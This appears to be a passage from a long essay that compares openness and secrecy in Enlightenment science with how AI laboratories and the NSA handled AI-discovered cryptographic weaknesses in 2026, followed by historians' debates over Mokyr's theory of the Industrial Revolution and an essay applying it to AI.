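If one authority decides for all ten and everybody obeys, the chance of suppression goes back up to 90 percent for both the book and the dangerous method. Partial coordination is less effective than it seems. If eight laboratories follow a common decision and two decide for themselves, the chance of secrecy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If the two outsiders see little danger and each is only 50 percent likely to withhold the method, that chance falls to about 23 percent.

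Real decisions are rarely independent. The physician Michael Servetus, who denied the doctrine of the Trinity, escaped from a Catholic prison in France in 1553, but Protestant Geneva burned him a few months later. The Catholic and Protestant authorities were enemies, but both condemned him. AI laboratories may likewise reach the same decision without coordinating when a danger is obvious.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse" (2016). If several well-meaning people can each release something, and each guesses independently whether release would do harm, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely one of them is badly wrong. The philosophers recommend that individuals give more weight to the group's judgement. In 1633 this advice would have favoured the Inquisition,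 because most scholars still believed that the Earth did not move.

The best reason for treating the two cases differently is that they involve different kinds of harm. A mistaken book about astronomy has no effect unless people believe it, and others can rebut it, whereas an attack on encryption works whether or not anyone agrees with it, and its author cannot take it back.

### The case for withholding

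Bostrom made an early version of the case for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly good in the near term, because it spreads useful tools cheaply, but he worried about the period just before AI becomes extremely powerful. If everyone publishes, the leading developers will be close together, and a leader only slightly ahead cannot stop to make a system safe without being overtaken. Secrecy could give the leader time to do this. Bostrom still favoured openness about safety techniques, which help whoever is in front.

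In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a narrower question, whether publishing a discovery gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the discovery anyway, whether they have the skill to use it, and how fast defenders can put a remedy in place. Computer security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after a delay, because the maker of a program can repair it within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying this custom, because some uses of AI exploit human gullibility or slow institutions, which a software update can't fix.

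Later advocates of secrecy wanted governments to enforce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories were protecting their methods so badly that China could steal them. He expected the most advanced research to end up in a government project with military-grade security.

By December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, was considering something similar for cryptography. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the proposals, citing two people familiar with them. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography research. The NSA would see significant code-breaking results first, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search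 for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. Governments often require clearances for contractors' secret work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

The same two people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) separately confirms for Axios that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. Both accounts concern cryptography, so they do not show that cybersecurity research in general was halted. VandeHei reports that the laboratories had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the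 work.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said officials were right to decide who sees what and when in this case. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has such a strong interest in it. In terms of the earlier calculation, the NSA is trying to replace several independent decisions with one.

### Replies to the case for secrecy

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), separates disclosure from research, which the NSA's request combines. She supports care about when and how researchers disclose an attack on a system in use, but she opposes slowing the research itself, because people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. If American researchers stop looking for attacks, they won't learn which systems to replace, while their adversaries keep looking. Goldwasser co-founded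 a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument is the standard one among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cited it in a joint statement even while they withheld results of their own.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The American government tried to control the export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually gave up. One reason was that supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan. Galileo's friends had also got around a ban by sending his work abroad.

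Secrecy also harms the people who keep the secrets. Geo News reports that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The laboratories employ many foreigners and would have to exclude them from this research unless the government granted exemptions.

The remaining objection is that an agency that gets the first look at new attacks can use them for spying before anyone repairs the weakness, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. VandeHei, who approves of the arrangement on the whole, reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". But secrecy keeps people from contesting the officials' decisions as well as the research. A company whose model the government rejects in secret cannot easily challenge the decision in public,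 and other scientists cannot judge whether the officials were right.

### Three results in cryptography

Three discoveries from 2026 make it possible to compare publication with secrecy in a single field.

HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, Anthropic described an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is measured in powers of two, so an attack that once needed 2^128 steps would need about 2^64. PostQuantum.com later reported that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

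Publication was plainly right in this case. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack gave criminals nothing to exploit, and the designers could remove the weakness by withdrawing the proposal. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, governments and companies might have adopted a flawed standard.

The decision was harder with Anthropic's results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that much quantum-resistant cryptography relies on. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, and organisations are already moving to them. Anthropic gave its results to several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on November 16 and published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day.

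The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. In principle, longer keys therefore add less security than experts had believed. At the key sizes now in use, however, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are already far from feasible. It also needs a large quantum computer. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, and says the important question is whether they can reduce its computing requirements enough to matter.

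The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace. It also told users to choose the highest security level they can and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, so the publication also pointed defenders to an alternative. This is close to how the Republic of Letters was supposed to work, although the two weeks' notice was a useful addition. Anthropic published these papers during its reported pause, so the pause evidently did not cover the release of every result.

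Anthropic and OpenAI took the opposite course on December 5, when they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

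The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions favour withholding the methods here. The vulnerable systems are widely used and take years to replace, so attackers could probably act on a full description before defenders could. Announcing only that a weakness exists still gives companies a reason to hurry. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their plans after the government's warning on December 2.

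But the public has to take the announcement largely on trust. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Independent cryptographers, however, cannot check this result as they checked the lattice papers, and users cannot tell which of their systems to replace first. In the absence of details, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

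### How long a secret lasts

Governments have kept cryptographic discoveries secret before. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the system now called RSA. Three researchers at MIT reinvented it in 1977 and published it. By 1974, IBM researchers had discovered a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, which they kept secret at the NSA's request until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. IBM had used the technique to strengthen the cipher it was designing, so the public got some benefit from the secret research. The secrecy lasted about four years in the first case and about sixteen in the second.

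AI has probably shortened these periods. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately within the same few months, which suggests that another laboratory with equally good models could too. It may not need a leak. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes run after hearing a rumour, and every foreign laboratory knew from the December announcement that there was something to find.

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how much time remains. Open weights matter because nobody can monitor or cut off a person who runs a model on his own machines. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October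 the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Open-weight models must be somewhat further behind the unreleased models that found the December weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable systems by several years and plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals, banks and small companies will mostly take longer. On these figures, secrecy might last until the best-prepared companies have finished, but probably not until everyone has. A pause in research uses up part of the same lead. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

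## From shared knowledge to industrial growth: the historians' dispute

Even when a scholar won credit and escaped the censor, his findings made people richer only if somebody used them, for example to build a better pump or bleach cloth more cheaply. Mokyr's third mechanism is the exchange between scholars and makers. Scholars' propositional knowledge improves makers' techniques, makers run into problems that existing theory doesn't explain, and scholars develop better theories by working on those problems. Historians have argued since at least the 1960s about how much this exchange contributed to the Industrial Revolution.

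### Why the exchange has to run both ways

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the return flow adds. Suppose scientific and technical knowledge both start at 100, and each year makers turn science into new techniques worth 2 percent of the scientific stock. If no knowledge flows back from makers to scholars, science stays at 100 and technique gains 2 points a year. After a century, technique has reached 300, but its growth has slowed from 2 percent a year to about 0.7 percent.

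If scholars learn from makers at the same rate, both stocks grow by 2 percent a year without slowing, and each reaches about 724 after a century. More generally, if technique gains a fraction a of the scientific stock each year, and science gains a fraction b of the technical stock, both eventually grow at this rate:

√(a × b)

With no return flow, b is zero and the growth rate falls towards zero. If the return flow is a quarter as strong as the outward one, growth settles at 1 percent a year instead of 2.

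Mokyr's claim has the same form, although nobody can measure knowledge on a single scale like this. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he argued that feedback between the two kinds of knowledge strengthened in the eighteenth century until it became "self-sustaining".

### Did Black's theory help Watt?

James Watt and the chemist Joseph Black are the best-known example. In the winter of 1763–64 Watt, who made instruments for the University of Glasgow, was repairing its model of a Newcomen engine. Steam filled the engine's cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal.

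Watt noticed that a little steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. Puzzled, he asked Black, who taught chemistry at the university. Black explained that water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, without getting hotter, and that the steam releases this heat when it condenses. Black called this heat latent heat and was already teaching his students about it. In 1765 Watt had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

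John Robison, a friend of both men, later wrote that Watt owed his invention to Black's theory. Watt denied that the theory had suggested the condenser to him, but said that Black's knowledge and his example of how to reason and experiment had helped a great deal. The historian Donald Fleming agreed with Watt in a 1952 article, arguing that the main waste came from reheating the cylinder, which an engineer could recognise and cure without knowing about latent heat. Other historians, such as David Philip Miller in *James Watt, Chemist* (2009), pay more attention to Watt's own scientific work.

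In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (2026), an essay about AI, C. P. Walker also describes influence in the other direction, crediting Watt's struggle with condensation for turning Black towards latent heat. The dates don't fit, because Black had measured the latent heat of steam by 1762. Watt's interest probably encouraged better measurements, which Black's assistant William Irvine made in 1764 and Watt later improved. The two men helped each other mostly with methods and measurements, so the case is weak evidence that a scientific theory produced the engine.

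### Did the first factories need science?

Peer Vries (2017) raises the same doubt about the Industrial Revolution as a whole. In *A Market for Ideas?*, his review of Mokyr's book, he accepts that Europe developed such a market but asks how it led to particular innovations. Modern growth began decades after the Enlightenment, and parts of Italy and Central Europe took part in the Enlightenment without becoming leaders in industry. Much of the new science was abstract, while craftsmen made many of the early industrial innovations in workshops, often with no connection to Enlightenment thinking. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey goes further and argues that science did not matter to most of the economy until the twentieth century.

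Mokyr once took a similar view. His early book *The Lever of Riches* described eighteenth-century technology as developing without major help from science, as Koschnick (2023) notes in *On the Shoulders of Science*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics. *The Gifts of Athena* reached a different conclusion partly by counting more things as knowledge of nature. Its category of propositional knowledge includes facts collected in encyclopaedias and by local improvement societies, as well as the work of people like Newton. This broader definition better describes what a manufacturer could use, but it also makes his conclusion harder to refute, since almost any literate craftsman had some such knowledge.

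Mokyr has three replies to the sceptics, and Vries largely accepts them. Science did contribute directly to some early technologies, including the steam engine and gas lighting. It also spread habits of experiment and careful argument among people who knew little theory. And without theory, even very good craftsmen would soon have reached the limit of what trial and error could teach. The third reply is the most persuasive because it concerns why growth continued. Vries agrees that the chemical and electrical industries of the late nineteenth century would have been unthinkable without science.

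Mokyr considers it very unlikely that modern growth could have begun without the Enlightenment, which makes the Enlightenment a necessary condition. But Vries notes that Mokyr doesn't really discuss whether it was also sufficient, and Vries thinks it almost certainly was not.

### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, gives scholars almost no role in his explanation of industrial growth. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argued that Britain adopted the new machines "because labour was expensive and coal was cheap". A labour-saving machine is worth buying only if it costs less than the labour it replaces. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once, earned its owner about 38 percent a year in England but only 2.5 percent in France. So French manufacturers could have understood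 the jenny and still decided against it.

Mokyr objects that Britain innovated in many industries, with very different needs for labour and fuel, so one set of prices can't explain all the innovation. With Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, he has also argued that English workers earned more because they produced more. If an English spinner earned 50 percent more than a French one but also spun 50 percent more yarn, each pound of yarn would cost the same in wages. A jenny would then save no more money in England than in France.

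Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) later compared the counties of England in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. They found that between the 1760s and the 1830s industry grew in places that started with low wages and high mechanical skills. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explained little. These results are awkward for Allen but do not refute him, because he compares Britain with other countries, and a Lancashire wage could be low for England but still high by French standards.

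### Skilled craftsmen and Britain's lead

The county results are awkward for Mokyr too, because they measure the skill of mechanics but not contact with scholars. *The Wheels of Change* (2022), which Mokyr wrote with Assaf Sarid and Karine van der Beek, makes the problem worse. It traces the trade of wrights, the highly skilled craftsmen who built and repaired machinery such as mills, to the medieval economy. Their skills were therefore older than the Republic of Letters, so it cannot have created them.

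Mokyr answers that Britain needed both the scholars and the craftsmen. Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied 759 British mechanics and engineers in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*. Most had learned their trade as apprentices, and formal education played only a minor part. More than 40 percent never took out a patent, and many relied on secrecy or on being first to sell. Yet these skilled workmen often published their work and joined public debates about technology. Evidently a mechanic could profit from keeping one method secret and still build his reputation by publishing another. The workmen's publications and debates show that the Enlightenment reached the workshop, but not how much their inventions owed to it.

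Meisenzahl and Mokyr also warned that textiles followed a different pattern and are a misleading guide to the whole economy. The warning applies to Mokyr's later work with Kelly and colleagues, because an earlier version of their county study specifically explains the growth of the textile industry.

Skill is also Mokyr's explanation for why Britain industrialised first. A network open to French, Dutch and Italian scholars cannot by itself explain an advantage that only Britain had. In the *Journal of the British Academy*, Mokyr (2021) attributed Britain's superior technical competence to its system of apprenticeship. On this account, useful knowledge was available across Europe, but Britain had more people who could turn it into working machines. Belgium, France and parts of Germany industrialised within a few decades of Britain, as one would expect if they had access to the same knowledge.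 But this explanation somewhat weakens the case for the Republic of Letters, because it attributes the timing and place of the Industrial Revolution to British workshops.

### Hodgson on institutions

In *Culture and institutions*, the economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2021) argues that Mokyr relies too heavily on remarkable individuals. He complains that Mokyr's book reads almost as if there would have been no Industrial Revolution without Francis Bacon. Bacon and Newton both lived through upheavals that made people receptive to new ideas, and Hodgson wants the explanation to include those upheavals, as well as law and finance. For example, when William of Orange invaded in 1688, he brought Dutch financial practices that transformed British government borrowing.

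Mokyr gives institutions a larger role than this criticism may suggest. He holds that they create the environment in which beliefs compete, as Hodgson acknowledges. Mokyr could also add Hodgson's upheavals to his account without giving up the market for ideas, since he already treats Europe's wars and rivalries as part of the setting. The two disagree about how much each cause contributed, which neither measures.

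Hodgson's second objection matters more for anyone who wants to imitate the Republic of Letters. A scientist can check only a tiny fraction of what he relies on, so science needs organisations with enough authority to vouch for results. Hodgson thinks the Republic had too little of this authority to establish modern science. He dislikes the phrase "market for ideas", which Mokyr uses more than sixty times, because it draws attention away from such organisations. Most ideas have no owner, and people exchange them in conversation without signing a contract.

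The phrase is easier to defend if it refers to scholars' services, because courts did compete to hire scholars, as David's work on patronage shows. Mokyr can answer the objection about authority by saying that the Royal Society and the Paris academy were part of the Republic. He would be right, but he would also be conceding that letters and goodwill were not enough.

### Measuring access to knowledge

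Economists have recently tried to settle parts of this dispute with data. Most measure whether people in a particular place had access to useful knowledge, but providing access was only one part of what the Republic of Letters did.

In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer counted some 7,000 French subscriptions to a late-1770s edition of the *Encyclopédie* and compared nearly 200 cities. The *Encyclopédie* was a reference work that described crafts as well as sciences. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once French industrialisation had begun. Literacy did not predict growth, which suggests that a small, well-informed elite mattered more than general schooling. The *Encyclopédie* was a product of the Republic of Letters, but every city could in principle buy it, so the comparison tests the effect of local readership. Having many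 subscribers may also have been a sign that a town was enterprising as much as a cause of its growth.

In *Flow of Ideas*, Francesco Cinnirella, Erik Hornung and Julius Koschnick studied the economic societies of eighteenth-century Germany, where officials, landowners and others met to discuss better ways of farming and manufacturing. The economists located about 3,300 members and found that regions with more of them produced more patents and more exhibitors at World's Fairs in the late nineteenth century. These regions also set up vocational schools earlier, which helps explain how an effect could last so long. The study again tests local access, although it comes closer to the meetings between scholars and makers that Mokyr describes.

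London's coffeehouses provide a seventeenth-century test. For a penny, about a tenth of a day's wage, a craftsman could sit and talk with a Fellow of the Royal Society. In *Coffeehouses and the Rise of Science*, Bounadi and Oehlen (2026) mapped coffeehouses, instrument shops and applied scientists (people who taught mathematics, wrote about it or made instruments) across 162 London parishes, decade by decade. They then compared parishes before and after their first coffeehouse opened, using the differences in opening dates.

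The numbers of applied scientists and instrument shops rose after the first coffeehouse opened and stayed higher. The gains were mostly among people with weak family ties to Oxford and Cambridge, and people with craft skills formed more connections with those who knew theory. London's first coffeehouse opened in 1652, and Bounadi and Oehlen estimate that coffeehouses accounted for 31 percent of the city's applied scientists over the next fifty years.

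That figure depends on the assumptions of the city model they fitted to their estimates, as well as on the records. The parish comparison also assumes that parishes with and without coffeehouses would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Even if these assumptions hold, the study is about local access in London, a century before the factories and far from most of them.

Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, tested a different part of Mokyr's theory, the belief that people could improve the world. They analysed the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900 and found that the vocabularies of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. In a 2023 version, based on 173,031 works, they had dated this to the late seventeenth century, so the timing depends a good deal on the sample. In that version,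 they also found that works combining science with political economy became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment. These findings are evidence about culture, but they do not test the Republic of Letters or access to knowledge.

Koschnick has made the first direct test of the feedback between theoretical and practical knowledge. In his thesis, he used computer analysis of texts to detect ideas passing between theoretical and practical works in England, and found that the signals in both directions grew stronger through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Patents whose language resembled that of science were also more innovative. He thinks precise measurement was the main link, which agrees with what Watt said he had learned from Black. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) develops the test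 for 1600 to 1800. Similar wording can show that two fields shared ideas, but it is less reliable evidence of who taught whom. The evidence is also English, so it is of little use for studying exchange across borders.

The closest thing to a test of the Europe-wide network is a simulation by De la Croix, Scebba and Zanardello (2026) in *Flora, Cosmos, Salvatio*. They collected data on the members of about 200 universities and 150 academies from 1084 to 1793, inferred which scholars had been at the same institution at the same time, and simulated how ideas would have passed between them. They study how ideas spread through institutions, and their method would miss links between scholars who knew each other only by letter. None of these studies measures how much the Republic of Letters as a whole added to economic growth.

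### Walker's case for a second Industrial Enlightenment

Walker's essay, published in spring 2026, is the fullest application of Mokyr's theory to AI found so far. AI does for today's specialists what encyclopaedias and economic societies did for eighteenth-century manufacturers. A battery engineer can now use chemistry he never studied, because a model explains it or a program applies it for him. Mitra Chem, which develops battery materials this way, says it has cut the time from laboratory to production by 90 percent.

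Walker thinks the problem is that scientists get little back from companies. A company's failures, such as a compound that didn't behave as predicted, are often the most useful observations for a scientist, but companies rarely share them with competitors or universities. In the earlier calculation, AI raises a but has little effect on b.

In Walker's best example, the return flow worked. In 2020 Toyota engineers in North America found that the solid electrolytes in experimental batteries were failing in a way no theory had predicted. Pores formed at an internal boundary and started cracks. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used the finding to revise the theory, and battery engineers got new design guidelines in return. But the exchange required a deliberate agreement between a company, a university and a national laboratory.

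AI may also make such discoveries harder to recognise. When Watt's engine wasted steam, he could check the seals and the fuel himself before deciding that something needed explaining. When an AI tool wrongly predicts that a material will work, an engineer has to work out whether he has found something new or whether the model, the sample or the sensor was at fault. Walker suggests copying the system doctors use to report unexpected reactions to drugs, so that researchers could look for patterns among many failed predictions.

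Companies might take part without giving up their secrets. In the MELLODDY project, ten drug companies trained shared models on 2.6 billion confidential data points without pooling the raw data. This is a useful precedent, although Walker admits that shared data are a poor substitute for letters between people working on the same problem. Training models this way is also a much narrower kind of openness than publishing methods or releasing weights.

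### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Walker's argument starts from the premise that AI is unlikely to do what Walker considers the deepest kind of science soon: noticing that a whole theory is wrong, or inventing the concepts for a new one. In spring 2026 there was decent evidence for this. Google DeepMind had examined 200 candidate solutions from its mathematical agent Aletheia and judged only 6.5 percent meaningfully correct. The mathematician Terence Tao had said that solutions found by AI alone had stalled. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, asked whether AI could come up with a new technique or ask the right question.

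By the end of the year much of this was out of date. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations was followed in October by a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The same month, Anthropic reported in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of a much faster method for the logic problem 3-SAT. Most experts had believed no such method existed. According to a summary on the blog Marginal Revolution in November, Tao's view was that AI had taken mathematics from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance".

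These results answer Litt's question about new techniques but not the one about asking the right question, because people had posed these problems years before. Walker had also expected AI to advance fastest in mathematics, where a computer can easily check a proof, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from. Nobody can check a new theory of battery failure that way. The premise now looks wrong for much of mathematics and remains unsettled for the laboratory sciences.

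The argument about the return flow still holds, and Walker partly anticipated this. Walker writes in one place that institutions would be an afterthought if full automation of science were imminent, but contradicts this elsewhere by writing that more powerful AI makes them matter more. The second statement is more convincing for experimental science, because however well a model reasons, it cannot explain cracks in a Toyota battery until someone reports them. Mathematics depends much less on such reports, since a proof requires no information from a factory.

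A company could avoid the problem by owning both sides of the exchange. Several firms are building automated laboratories in which AI proposes experiments and learns from the failures. AI developers are in a similar position, because they build the models, study why the models behave as they do, and receive users' complaints. The feedback Mokyr describes could then work very well inside a few firms while outsiders learned little from it. Eighteenth-century manufacturers had less chance of keeping the exchange in-house, because most of the scholars they needed worked for somebody else and wanted to publish.
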